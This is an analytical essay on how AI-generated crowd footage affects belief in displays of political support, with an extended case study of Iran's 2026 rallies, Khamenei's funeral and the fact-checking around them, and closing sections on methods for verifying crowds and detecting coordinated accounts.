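Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume videos are synthetic. Their overall figures don't support this, because participants called about 47 percent of the clips AI-generated when half of them were. The tendency does appear in nature scenes, where participants judged slightly more than half of the real clips to be AI-generated.

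Clips of wars, disasters and public emergencies are closer to footage of rallies and protests. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used nine generators to continue real clips of such events from their first frames. Reviewers spotted 68.6 percent of the fakes from open-source generators, but 52.9 percent of those from commercial ones. The five reviewers unanimously mistook 633 of the generated clips for real ones.

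| Study | Clips | Fakes spotted | Real clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | One person speaking | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | Crises, open-source generators | 68.6% | – |
| Liang and colleagues | Crises, commercial generators | 52.9% | – |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Made from a text description | 43% | 64% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Real clip extended beyond its frame | 49% | 64% |
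| Sarfraz and colleagues | Made from a still image | 79% | 64% |

If viewers judged crowds as well as the volunteers in *DF26* judged speakers, they would accept about 27 of the 36 real crowds and 24 of the 51 fakes. The chance that an accepted crowd came from a strong regime would be 0.53, compared with 0.41 across all 87 crowds, so viewers would still be far from certain. If every weak regime used the LTX method, that chance would be 0.42, and looking closely would hardly help.

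How well people tell photographs from AI-generated images depends heavily on which pictures they see. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), an experiment run between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people classified portraits correctly 85.2 percent of the time on average. But two thirds of the pictures in the pool were AI-generated, so calling every picture AI would have scored about 67 percent. Accuracy fell with age by about 0.6 percentage points a year among people using phones, or about 18 points between the ages of 30 and 60. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used pictures chosen to be difficult, and its 165 participants averaged 54 percent.

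People seem to find AI-generated text and voices at least as hard to recognize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook text by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for human writing 77 percent of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time.

The largest test of AI-written news is by Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*. In May and June 2025 they surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries. Each person judged eight short illustrated items about Russia's war in Ukraine, half of them true and half false. GPT-4o had produced half of each kind, and the respondents did not know which. They rated 47 percent of the AI items as mostly or completely real, compared with 44 percent of the human ones. The pattern was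 almost the same in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine, where people might be expected to know more about the war.

Familiarity with a subject can also make people more trusting of fakes. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants rejected 28 percent of genuine clips of unfamiliar people but only 10 percent of those of familiar people. However, their accuracy on some deepfakes of familiar people was 23 percent. By analogy, a resident of the capital may be quicker than a foreigner to accept a video of the main square, real or fake.

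### Labels and warnings

If people can't spot fakes, platforms can label them. China and the European Union require labels on some AI-generated content. Experiments have tested whether such labels make people believe an item less or make an argument less persuasive.

Stefkovics and Gere describe two earlier sets of experiments, in the United States and Britain, in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, even if the headlines were true or written by a person. Altay and Gilardi, who ran one of the sets, attributed this to people assuming that AI had done all the work. Other studies that Stefkovics and Gere cite found that labels did not necessarily reduce belief.

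Labels seem to have less effect on persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 percentage points regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, although most participants believed the label.

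Labeling an image of a rally as AI-generated should weaken its effect more than labeling a policy argument would, because a picture of a crowd is evidence of support only if the crowd existed, while an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. These experiments didn't test this, and some viewers of the Traoré videos kept sharing them after learning they were fake.

Labels can also mislead people. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* (2026) describes an experiment by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang in Beijing with 433 participants, in which an AI label lowered trust in true posts about science and raised it in false ones. Missing labels may mislead people too. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false stories made stories without warnings seem more accurate. A government that controls its country's platforms could exploit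 this by labelling its opponents' videos and leaving its own unlabelled.

General warnings that fakes are common carry a different risk, because they don't tell people which items to doubt. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) cites research suggesting that awareness of misinformation can make accurate information less credible. Seeing a fake may have a similar effect. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes a small German experiment in which people who had watched a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after learning that it was fake. The researchers showed them only one short deepfake and didn't check whether the effect lasted.

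Many people doubt true news even without a warning. In the 27-country survey, respondents rated 57 percent of the true items and 34 percent of the false ones as mostly or completely real, so they misjudged true items more often (43 percent) than false ones. Stefkovics and Gere note that a recent meta-analysis found the same pattern, and that most news people see in everyday life is true. A warning that made everyone a little more sceptical could therefore cause more errors on true news than it prevented on false news.

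### The liar's dividend

People who expect fakes are easier to convince that real evidence is fake. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage this gives liars the "liar's dividend."

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested how people react when politicians falsely dismiss real scandals as fake, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In two of the experiments, some participants read about the remark and others watched it on video. Some then read a false claim by the politician that the story was fake news or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true these days, and in the other, the politician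 blamed opponents. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

Used against written reports, the claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when it stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people unwilling to support the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

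Three of the four comparisons for video showed no clear gain. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The experiments can't show whether the dividend had begun to extend to video by then, because that survey came just after an election, when partisan feeling was strong. Awareness of deepfakes had also grown, with the share of participants who had never heard of them falling from 22 percent in early 2021 to 8 percent in late 2022.

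Two other findings make the dividend look less like a product of new technology. Calling a story misinformation did not clearly work better than denying it, which politicians could always do. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the misinformation claim also eliminated the politician's gain. Independent fact-checkers are scarcer and easier to punish where the government controls the press.

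Grohmann and colleagues did find that politicians can benefit more from calling a real video fake than from apologizing. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician averaged 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other averaged 4.07 and 3.01.

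This doesn't contradict the American results, because an apology for being drunk is itself damaging. The study had no group that saw the clip without any response, so it can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. It is better evidence about belief, since participants were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated after reading a claim that it was. Even those who read an apology rated one clip 4.09 on average, on a scale where 4 meant undecided, so many were unsure about a genuine video that its subject had admitted to.

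The German claims did not reduce general trust in the media, and neither did the American claims when compared with silence, so people can accept one false excuse without concluding that nothing is real.

### A dividend for both sides

A government can dismiss a real protest as fake, just as its critics can dismiss real support. In 2017, Syria's president Bashar al-Assad responded to an Amnesty International report by saying that anything could be forged these days. In 2026, a user wrongly suspected that the people behind Trump in Kentucky were AI-generated. Governments face the same doubt when real supporters turn out for them.

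Even people who examine a clip carefully may keep the opinion they started with. At the *DF26* rates, a real clip is about 1.6 times as likely as a generated one to pass for real. Suppose an opponent of the government thinks a video of a loyalist rally is 20 percent likely to be genuine. If the video looks real, Bayes' rule raises that figure to only 29 percent. A supporter who starts at 80 percent ends at 87. A protest video that looked equally real would leave them just as far apart, with the roles reversed.

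Doubt about whether footage is real probably hurts protesters more than a government that can still give orders. People in other towns may know about a protest only from video, and someone who needs to see 1,000 others before joining will stay at home if they dismiss real footage of 5,000 as generated. A government whose rally footage nobody believes can still show its capacity by putting police on the streets. The exception is a government that has real popular support and wants credit for it, because police can't demonstrate that support.

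### "Don't Panic (Yet)"

Simon and Altay argue that fears about generative AI and elections are exaggerated, and that the predicted damage did not occur in the 2023–24 election cycle, when nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote. *The AI Election Panic*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results.

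Their main reason is that mass persuasion rarely works, with or without AI. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. Propagandists also struggle to reach people who have many other things to watch. Party loyalty, income and identity shape votes more than any clip does.

In response to the fear that people will stop believing anything, Simon and Altay argue that audiences judge a video by its source as well as by how it looks. Staged photographs and Photoshop raised similar worries, but people still largely trusted pictures. As fakes multiply, audiences may rely more on sources they already trust. Simon and Altay accept that the liar's dividend is real but doubt that AI adds much to it, since politicians have always lied about unwelcome evidence and people mostly believe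 the denials that suit them.

Simon and Altay's article is about democracies and leaves open how far it applies to autocracies. Relying on trusted sources works well where independent newspapers can send a reporter to the scene. Where the state owns the main broadcasters and blocks foreign ones, people may only have friends who were there to rely on. Simon and Altay's point about persuasion also has less force in autocracies, because a display of support can deter people without making them like the government any more.

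Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against mistaking the calm of 2024 for stability. Since Simon and Altay published in July 2025, generators have improved enough that people miss about half the fakes in some tests. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, reported in April that platforms were carrying AI videos of politicians saying things they had never said. Some ran as paid advertisements despite restrictions on political advertising. Hendrix (2026) observes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, that millions of people now use chatbots to find and create information about elections.

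The newer evidence on persuasion is mixed. In the chatbot experiment on basic income, covert argument hardly moved opinion, as Simon and Altay would expect, but one open conversation moved it considerably. These findings weaken the comparison between AI and Photoshop, which needed a skilled user and could not hold a conversation, but they don't show that AI has decided an election.

### Experiments without consequences

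Most of these experiments took place in democracies, and almost all measured reactions to single items. A state broadcaster can show loyal crowds every night for years, and people may grow more sceptical or stop paying attention. The American and German scandals concerned a politician's conduct, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a disputed crowd.

Detection tests also tell people to look for fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users judge suspicious items together, notes that earlier research mostly relied on fixed material and explicit tasks. Outside a laboratory, people can ask a friend or look for another video of the same event, but they may also scroll past a clip without wondering whether it is real.

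In many of the tests, half the items were fake. If only 10 of every 1,000 clips in a feed were fake, a person with the *DF26* error rates would reject 5 of the fakes and 238 real clips. People who expected so few fakes would presumably reject fewer clips of either kind, but the tests don't measure how many fewer.

Participants also lost nothing by being wrong. Someone deciding whether to join a protest might mistake a generated loyalist crowd for a real one and miss a chance that won't come again, or dismiss a real crowd as generated and walk into a square full of the government's armed supporters. Fear might make people check more carefully or stay at home whenever they were unsure, and a survey with nothing at stake can't show which.

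## Iran in 2026: real crowds, fake crowds and disbelief

In December 2025 the collapse of Iran's currency set off protests that spread to at least 180 cities. On 8 and 9 January 2026 the security forces killed thousands of people, and the authorities cut almost all internet and phone connections. Euronews' *Iran parades armed women in streets as questions over AI videos grow* gives the government's death toll as 3,117 and the UN Special Rapporteur's as at least 5,000, and reports that insiders and human rights organisations fear it could have reached 32,000 or more. With the country offline, outsiders had little chance of narrowing that range and similar trouble judging the size of crowds.

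### January: rallies and the blackout

On 12 January the government held its own rallies. President Trump had repeatedly threatened to intervene, and Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, called the rallies a "warning" to the United States, RTÉ reported. The intended audience therefore included foreigners.

DW pointed out that the rallies were easier to verify than the protests. The rallies took place in the open, some with armed guards in view, and state media and international photo agencies covered them. People who filmed protests took a much greater risk. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a Carnegie Endowment article by Alimardani and Rigot (2026), reports that guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone who had protest footage. Some photographs that reached the human rights group WITNESS from Shiraz showed only blood on a pavement, because raising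 the phone higher would have been dangerous.

In *Iran's Invisible Dead*, HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitoring group, accused the photo agencies of whitewashing a massacre by distributing almost only pro-government pictures. The blackout could have caused that imbalance even if the agencies were unbiased. Either way, a foreign reader who saw only genuine pictures could have been badly misled about what Iranians wanted.

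AI videos replaced some of the missing footage. Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*, reported that NewsGuard, a US company that tracks disinformation, had found seven, with about 3.5 million views in total. In one, women smashed a vehicle belonging to the Basij, the paramilitary force that helped suppress the protests. In another, a protester renamed a street after Trump. Government supporters shared AI videos of large counter-protests. A NewsGuard analyst said foreign users were making such videos to advance their own narratives. The government may therefore not have made the counter-protest videos.

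Iran's state broadcaster, IRIB, aired what it called the first aerial video of the Tehran march, with a reporter apparently in a helicopter. Viewers noticed that the wind blew his hair but not his clothes, and that he had no seat belt or headset. Readers added a note on X saying he had stood in front of a green screen. Iran International, an exile outlet that opposes the government, reported these doubts and the reporter's insistence that the footage was authentic. Even if the reporter wasn't in a helicopter, the crowd could still have been there, although some users suspected that IRIB had reused older pictures of it.

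### February: the Ilam video

The next dispute was over a rally on 11 February, the anniversary of the Islamic Republic, in the western province of Ilam. Most people in Ilam are Kurdish, and in January security forces had fired heavy weapons at protesters there. A large loyal crowd in Ilam would have been more surprising than one in Tehran, so the government had more to gain from showing one there.

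Fars, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, posted a video of the rally that it said came from IRIB. Users asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the video was real. The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026) reports that Grok's answer described signs of editing and repeated sections, "like mirroring the crowd", but did not classify the whole video as AI-generated. Fars replied that "hostile movements" had called the pictures a product of AI because the turnout was so impressive. The reply, as quoted, doesn't mention mirroring, which ordinary editing software can do.

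A chatbot's opinion is poor evidence of whether an image is real or fake. After Khamenei's death, a parody account asked Grok about a genuine photograph of women crying over his picture. Grok suggested the photograph was fabricated, and the account then accused the Canadian broadcaster CBC of using AI to create fake stories. AFP's *Canadian broadcaster did not publish AI-generated image after Khamenei’s death* notes that The Guardian and Radio Free Europe had published the same photograph. The Ilam video may well exaggerate a real crowd, but Grok's answer doesn't settle it.

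### March and April: doubts during the war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei that day. His son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March, and on 9 March a crowd filled Tehran's Enghelab Square to celebrate. The New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of the crowd.

An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said that the picture showed "digital manipulation", citing an even noise texture across the crowd, unusually clean areas around the fountain and a suspiciously regular density of flags. Conservative commentators spread the claim, and some said the picture dated from 2020. According to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, the newspaper replied that the picture was genuine, and that the analysts had worked from a reposted copy and mistaken the effects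 of image compression for tampering.

A few days later, Trump went further, saying that pictures of 250,000 people at a rally for Mojtaba Khamenei were "totally AI generated" and that the event "never took place", according to a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026). Trump did not say which pictures he meant, and Reuters could not find a Western report that gave the figure of 250,000. But Reuters and many other news organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after the appointment. Trump may have been right to doubt the number, but he was wrong if he meant that no such crowds had gathered.

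In April people also began to doubt videos of armed women riding through at least six cities in convoys with the Revolutionary Guards. State television broadcast some of the clips, and outlets close to the Guards called the parades a "jihad of women". Researchers and social media users pointed to visual inconsistencies, and Euronews could not verify the clips. Nobody has shown whether the videos are authentic, show real parades but were edited, or are partly invented.

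Some women in the clips also drew attention because they did not wear the full hijab that Iranian law requires. This is weaker evidence of fakery than it may seem, because journalists and researchers had already seen unveiled women at real rallies. Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, quotes one such woman, whom security forces had beaten at earlier protests. She said she would attend the rallies even if the government promised to execute her after the war, because an occupied or partitioned Iran would leave nothing to build a civil movement on.

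### Using AI to deny deaths

People also dismissed evidence of killings as fake. In January, videos and photographs from the Kahrizak morgue, south of Tehran, showed bodies on the ground of the courtyard. Pro-government accounts claimed that a photograph of a young woman mourning there was AI-generated. The France 24 Observers, a team that verifies images from the public, found the same wall in the photograph and in two videos filmed at the morgue, then matched the wall and a nearby building to a satellite image. The blog Tunnel Wall (2026) quotes their account at length.

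In April, Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator who had also attacked the New York Times picture, posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked Tehran streets as a scene from the January killings. Fact-checkers soon exposed it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the government claim that all evidence of the massacre was suspect. They don't quote any official using the image this way, so its effect is uncertain, but government supporters had already made that argument in the Kahrizak case.

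The government's opponents did the same. On 28 February, US strikes hit a school in the southern city of Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Verification showed it was authentic.

Iranian officials had helped create this disbelief. During the war of June 2025, state television showed a picture of a supposedly downed jet. Fact-checkers judged the picture to be machine-generated. EDMO reports that state television withdrew the claim on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". Alimardani and Rigot write that some Iranians assumed in June 2025 that the government was inventing civilian deaths, until they saw the damage themselves. Generative AI supplied some of the fakes, but decades of official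 lying had already given people reason to doubt the government.

### July: a real funeral with fake pictures

Khamenei's funeral began in Tehran on 4 July and ended with his burial in Mashhad on 9 July. The government was negotiating with the United States over a permanent end to the war at the time. It encouraged the turnout to show strength and unity, according to Jones's DW report *Iran* (2026). The foreign delegations also provided a kind of endorsement. Pakistan's prime minister and Iraq's president attended, according to Michigan Public's *Huge crowds of mourners join a funeral procession* (2026), and Saudi Arabia sent a delegation although Iran had attacked a US base there in March.

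The crowds were real and very large, but the estimates range from 600,000 to 24 million.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Some media outlets and government supporters | Funeral | 20–24 million |
| Factnameh, fact-checkers based in Canada | Funeral | 600,000–3 million |
| DW | Tehran procession | "millions" |
| Associated Press | Tehran procession | Apparently more than the 1 million or so at a general's funeral in 2020 |
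| Organisers | Qom procession | About 4 million |
| A local property developer | Qom procession | 800,000–1 million |

Tehran Bureau, an outlet critical of the government, reports the first two figures and the two for Qom. The Associated Press comparison comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also described helicopter footage from state television. Another Inquirer headline, *Hundreds of thousands attend ayatollah's funeral procession* (2026), was more cautious. The highest claim would have required about a quarter of Iran's 92 million people to attend. Factnameh's range is more plausible, though its upper figure is five times its lower one. Videos from the Azadi Tower also seemed to show fewer people than state outlets had reported.

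Even 3 million mourners, about 3 percent of the population, would reveal little about how popular the government is. If only 15 percent of Iranians backed it, that would be nearly 14 million people, more than four times the size of the procession. A government that most people hated could therefore draw an enormous crowd without compelling anyone.

This crowd was mixed. The city offered free transport round the clock, and attendees received food. Street cleaners attended in uniform with pictures of Mojtaba Khamenei, and critics alleged that some had to come or lose their jobs. The Qom developer thought most people had come by bus from other cities. In Orato's *Three days at Ayatollah Khamenei’s funeral changed everything I thought I knew* (2026), a reporter met a woman without a headscarf near the procession who openly rejected the Islamic Republic and its ideology.

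The funeral was better evidence of the state's capacity. Four months after a bombing campaign began, the state moved, fed and guarded huge crowds in several cities. Social media users guessed that the ceremony cost about $44–47 million, but the government published no budget. Organisers had more trouble controlling people at the procession than bringing them there. Hardliners who opposed negotiations shouted "death to the compromiser" at President Masoud Pezeshkian and chased the foreign minister with stones. In Mashhad, state television cut its sound at times to keep similar chants off the air.

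A generated crowd carries no such risk, and people on both sides shared some. The France 24 Observers checked a video and a picture that government supporters had shared, and *Regime supporters and opponents share AI-generated images of Khamenei's funeral* (Droubi, 2026) republished their findings in Arabic. The video, which had more than 370,000 views on X, showed a packed Grand Mosalla, the prayer complex where Khamenei's body lay. Its dome was beige, whereas the real one is blue, and a large arch was missing. The picture, of crowds around the Azadi Tower, had over 100,000 views, and several African news outlets used it. It contained a hidden watermark from ChatGPT's image generator and showed rows of trees that do not appear in a satellite image from 6 July.

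Fact Crescendo's *AI-Generated Image and Video Falsely Shared as Real Footage* also identified a fake aerial video, but stressed that the funeral was real. People had little need to share fakes, since there was plenty of genuine footage of large crowds. The fakes were also useful to critics. The Algemeiner's opinion article *The Funeral the Cameras Missed* (2026) discounted bused-in students, foreign pilgrims and "possibly manufactured imagery", and concluded that the funeral was hardly a national wake.

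### A leader seen only in pictures

Mojtaba Khamenei did not attend his father's funeral and had not appeared in public since taking office. He was reportedly badly wounded in the strike that killed his father, and Israel had threatened to kill him. That threat would have given even a healthy leader good reason to hide, so his absence was weak evidence that he was too ill to rule.

Other people filled the gap with invented appearances. ASL19's *AI is Shaping The Online Narrative Around the War* (2026), from a group that checks Persian-language claims, describes AI videos of speeches by the new leader and of public reactions to him that never happened. In July many people believed a video that showed him at Khamenei's funeral as a cardboard cut-out. *Did Mojtaba attend Khamenei's funeral as a cardboard cut-out?* (2026), a fact check by the Chinese site ifeng, found that the video was made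 with Grok's video generator. The clip had a label on X identifying it as Grok-generated.

The government also used AI for the supreme leader's image. In September his accounts on X published a new official photograph labelled as made with AI. Díaz-Merry (2026) confirmed in *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán* that AI had edited both this photograph and an earlier one. An edited photograph could not show whether he was well enough to be seen.

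### Two hundred nights

Loyalists had rallied every night since the war began, and on 15 September Iran started celebrating the 200th day of rallies. A political scientist quoted in a pro-government article by Ahad (2026) called the gatherings a "counter-signal" to Western claims that Iran was unstable. State media called them spontaneous, but some residents disagreed. "It's all a government thing," one told The National (2026). The Stimson Center, a US think tank, concluded that some gatherings were spontaneous and that the state organised others.

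It also found that the purpose of the nightly crowds had changed. After the ceasefire of 8 April, hardline factions used the crowds to attack negotiations with the United States and the officials conducting the talks. By the time of the funeral, the same movement was shouting at the president. A foreign analyst who took the crowds as a sign of unity behind the government would have missed this split. The crowds probably showed loyalty to the Islamic Republic, but some of the people in them were trying to force its government to change course.

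The Israeli news site Ynet has no reason to flatter Iran. In its coverage of the anniversary, *Won't leave until Zionist regime destroyed*, Ben Ari (2026) treats the broadcasts as a sustained propaganda effort but also cites an Iran expert's warning against dismissing the government's genuine support base. The Basij promised in a statement that the nation would stay in the streets for as long as "the interests of the regime dictate", which fits both views.

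### Why the protests stopped

Iran in 2026 might look like a case in which displays of support deterred protest. The January protests faded in the same weeks that the government began its rallies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that by early April no uprising had followed, although Trump and Israel had signalled that they would call for one. In March, Asadzade found no significant reports of anti-government demonstrations since the attack and no credible reports of significant defections from the Revolutionary Guards.

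But the killings came first. *Iran Protests Enter a Contained Phase as Repression Intensifies*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, attributes the decline in protests to lethal force, mass arrests and the blackout. DW's later *Iran at war* (2026) cites Amnesty International's count of more than 6,000 arbitrary arrests and at least 39 political executions since the war began. People who had seen neighbours shot would have known that protest was dangerous without a rally.

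The war gave people other reasons to stay at home. Asadzade argues that the bombing made many Iranians put safety first, and that talk of redrawing Iran's borders stirred nationalism even among critics. These effects would have changed what people wanted, not how many others they expected to protest.

The physical presence of real rallies may have had an added effect. According to *War Handed Public Space Back to Iran's Regime*, published by the Middle East Forum, a US advocacy group, critics stayed in because of patrols and checkpoints while loyalists took over the streets. A women's rights activist in Tehran told DW that the gatherings were meant to show that the government had regained control. Neither account covers whether Iranians thought most of their neighbours supported the government.

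The AI videos are much less likely to have deterred anyone inside Iran. In January, connectivity fell to about 1 percent of normal, according to Iran International, and DW reports that an 88-day nationwide shutdown ended only partly in late May. Some people got round the restrictions, but most could not have seen the generated crowds on X or TikTok. A government can use online fakes to discourage its own citizens only if it lets them stay online, where they can also organise.

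A researcher could separate the effect of rallies from that of killings by comparing cities where security forces had been equally violent but the rallies differed in size. The blackout would make both the violence and the size of the rallies hard to measure.

### Who was deceived abroad

The clearest cases of people believing the fakes are the African outlets that used the generated Azadi Tower picture and the European newsrooms that ran SalamPix pictures. Hundreds of thousands of people also watched the fakes on X, but watching a video doesn't mean believing it. The funeral fakes depicted an event that did happen, so a reader misled by the Azadi Tower picture would still have been right to think that a vast crowd had gathered.

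The state also tried to influence journalists without AI. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes a curated tour for foreign journalists in February, and Tehran Bureau reports that Iran invited 500 supportive influencers to the funeral. JNS's *At Khamenei's funeral, a fixer's lens brings propaganda, not clarity*, an opinion piece from a pro-Israel outlet, accuses The Associated Press, The Wall Street Journal and The Guardian of relying on propagandised images or numbers. It objects to real footage chosen by the state, which was a more important source of distortion than generated pictures.

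The most consequential foreign mistake was to underestimate the regime. On 28 February Trump told Iranians to "take over your government", and the Stimson Center reports that he had initially embraced Israeli intelligence scenarios for an uprising. Those who expected one overestimated how ready Iranians were to revolt during a war, underestimated the state's capacity, or both. Dismissing crowds as AI-generated cannot have caused this mistake, because Trump dismissed the rally for Mojtaba Khamenei two weeks after the war began.

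### Who stopped believing

Loss of credibility is the best documented of the three outcomes. Within five months, people wrongly rejected photographs of the Enghelab Square crowd and of women mourning Khamenei as fake, and Trump apparently did the same with whole rallies. Technical language made the case against the New York Times picture look like expert analysis. Tech Policy Press reports that there was more AI material about the war than even professional newsrooms could check, which left such claims unanswered for longer.

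However, the best-known doubters already opposed the Iranian government before they saw the pictures, and some were defending a war. They may have cited AI to support what they already believed. No survey from these months compares how much neutral viewers trusted footage of Iranian rallies before and after the fakes spread, so we can't tell from the visible accusations how many people changed their minds.

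Iranians who doubted the rallies often accepted that the crowds were real but questioned why people had joined them, as did the Tehran resident who called the rallies "a government thing." For a government that wants to be seen as popular, this doubt is harder to answer than a claim that the crowds were fake. The New York Times could defend its photograph by naming the photographer and the date, but the photograph could not show how many people had come willingly.

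## How displays of support can be checked

### Whether a crowd was there

Fact-checkers who find an anonymous clip of a rally have to work out the place and time from the clip itself. They usually match buildings, walls and trees with satellite images or older photographs, as the France 24 Observers did with the generated picture of the Azadi Tower. This exposes scenery that a generator has invented, but it works much less well on a fake made from a real photograph of the place.

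Footage from other cameras is a stronger check. Two people filming the same moment from opposite sides should record the same banners and the same gaps in the crowd, so a forger would need several matching clips from accounts that seem unconnected. The cameras must be independent, so three newspapers printing one agency's picture count as a single source. Enough people must also be free to film, which Iran's blackout in January 2026 largely prevented.

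Satellites can record a rally without local witnesses, but their images show little detail. In *Crowd Detection Using Very-Fine-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues labelled more than 120,000 people in images of China where each person covers about three by three pixels. Of the points their best program marked as people, 73 percent were correct, and its overall score implies that it missed about 40 percent of the people. Street lamps look much like people in these images, so the researchers compared images from different days and ruled out objects that had not moved. The satellites they used pass over a place only every three to five days, and clouds can block the view, so a government can easily hold a rally that no satellite records.

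### How many people came

To estimate a crowd's size, a checker multiplies the area it covers by the number of people per square metre. Density is the hardest part, according to The Ferret, a Scottish fact-checking outlet. *Visualising crowd density*, by Keith Still, a professor who studies crowds, illustrates densities from one to six people per square metre and labels five the maximum and six high risk. MapChecking, a website that fact-checkers use, lets anyone outline an area on a map and choose a density. In *Crowd counting tool*, its creator, Catel, warns that people easily overestimate density because crowds rarely pack evenly, and shows how full a square with only two people per square metre can look from a low angle.

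An aerial picture makes a crowd estimate more accurate because the checker can divide the crowd into zones of similar density, such as a packed area near the stage and a thinner one at the back. An expert recommends this method in Live Science's *How Is Crowd Size Estimated?*

| Zone | Area (m²) | People per m², low–high | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the stage | 6,000 | 3–4 | 18,000 | 24,000 |
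| Middle | 12,000 | 1–2 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Back | 12,000 | 0.25–0.5 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Whole square | 30,000 | | 33,000 | 54,000 |

At Still's maximum density, the square would hold 150,000 people, so an official claim of 200,000 at one time must be false. A claim of 60,000 is only slightly above the estimate, so the checker could not confidently rule it out. Marches are harder to count. The Ferret gives Still's rule of thumb of about 2.5 people per square metre for a moving parade, but people join and leave along the route, so more may attend over a day than any single picture shows.

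None of this shows whether people came freely. In 2024, election observers from the US-based Carter Center (2025) saw public buses taking people to President Nicolás Maduro's campaign events in Maracaibo, Venezuela. From the air, a passenger who was forced to attend looks the same as a supporter who wanted a free ride. Evidence of compulsion has to come from written orders, attendance lists or the people themselves, such as the four Nicaraguan employees who described the Managua rally.

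### Whether online supporters are independent

A checker can learn almost nothing from a single friendly comment, even if software wrote it. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on online deception, explains that researchers who examine accounts one at a time can miss coordination that they would see by comparing them. Researchers record what each account posts, when it posts and which links it shares, then look for groups of accounts whose activity overlaps more than that of independent people would.

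In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) applied a simple check to Chinese-language accounts in the part of X that the platform classifies as Japanese. They looked for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. Before comparing posts, they removed emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters. After this cleanup, 65.6 million posts shared a single wording, though only 2,327 of them had matched exactly before.

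Researchers found 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X. The platform had suspended 96.8 percent of them, compared with 22 percent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. X doesn't publish its reasons for suspensions, but the gap suggests that the method mostly found accounts the platform also considered abusive. The content was overwhelmingly non-political, and most reactions in the large cascades the researchers could observe came from the coordinated accounts. Finding a coordinated network therefore doesn't by itself show that a regime is behind it or that it has reached anyone else.

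Language models make repeated text easy to avoid. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors against this by adding AI-written campaigns about invented subjects to real data from 195 Telegram channels. It scored each detector by how well it ranked the planted channels above the ordinary ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method of detection | Campaign it catches | Score | Change that defeats it | Score after the change |
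|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1 | Rewording each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same moment | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreading posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |

A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign in which each channel posted about the planted story four times a day, including those that mixed English and Russian. But when each channel posted about it only once a day, the ten most suspicious channels included at most one planted channel on average.

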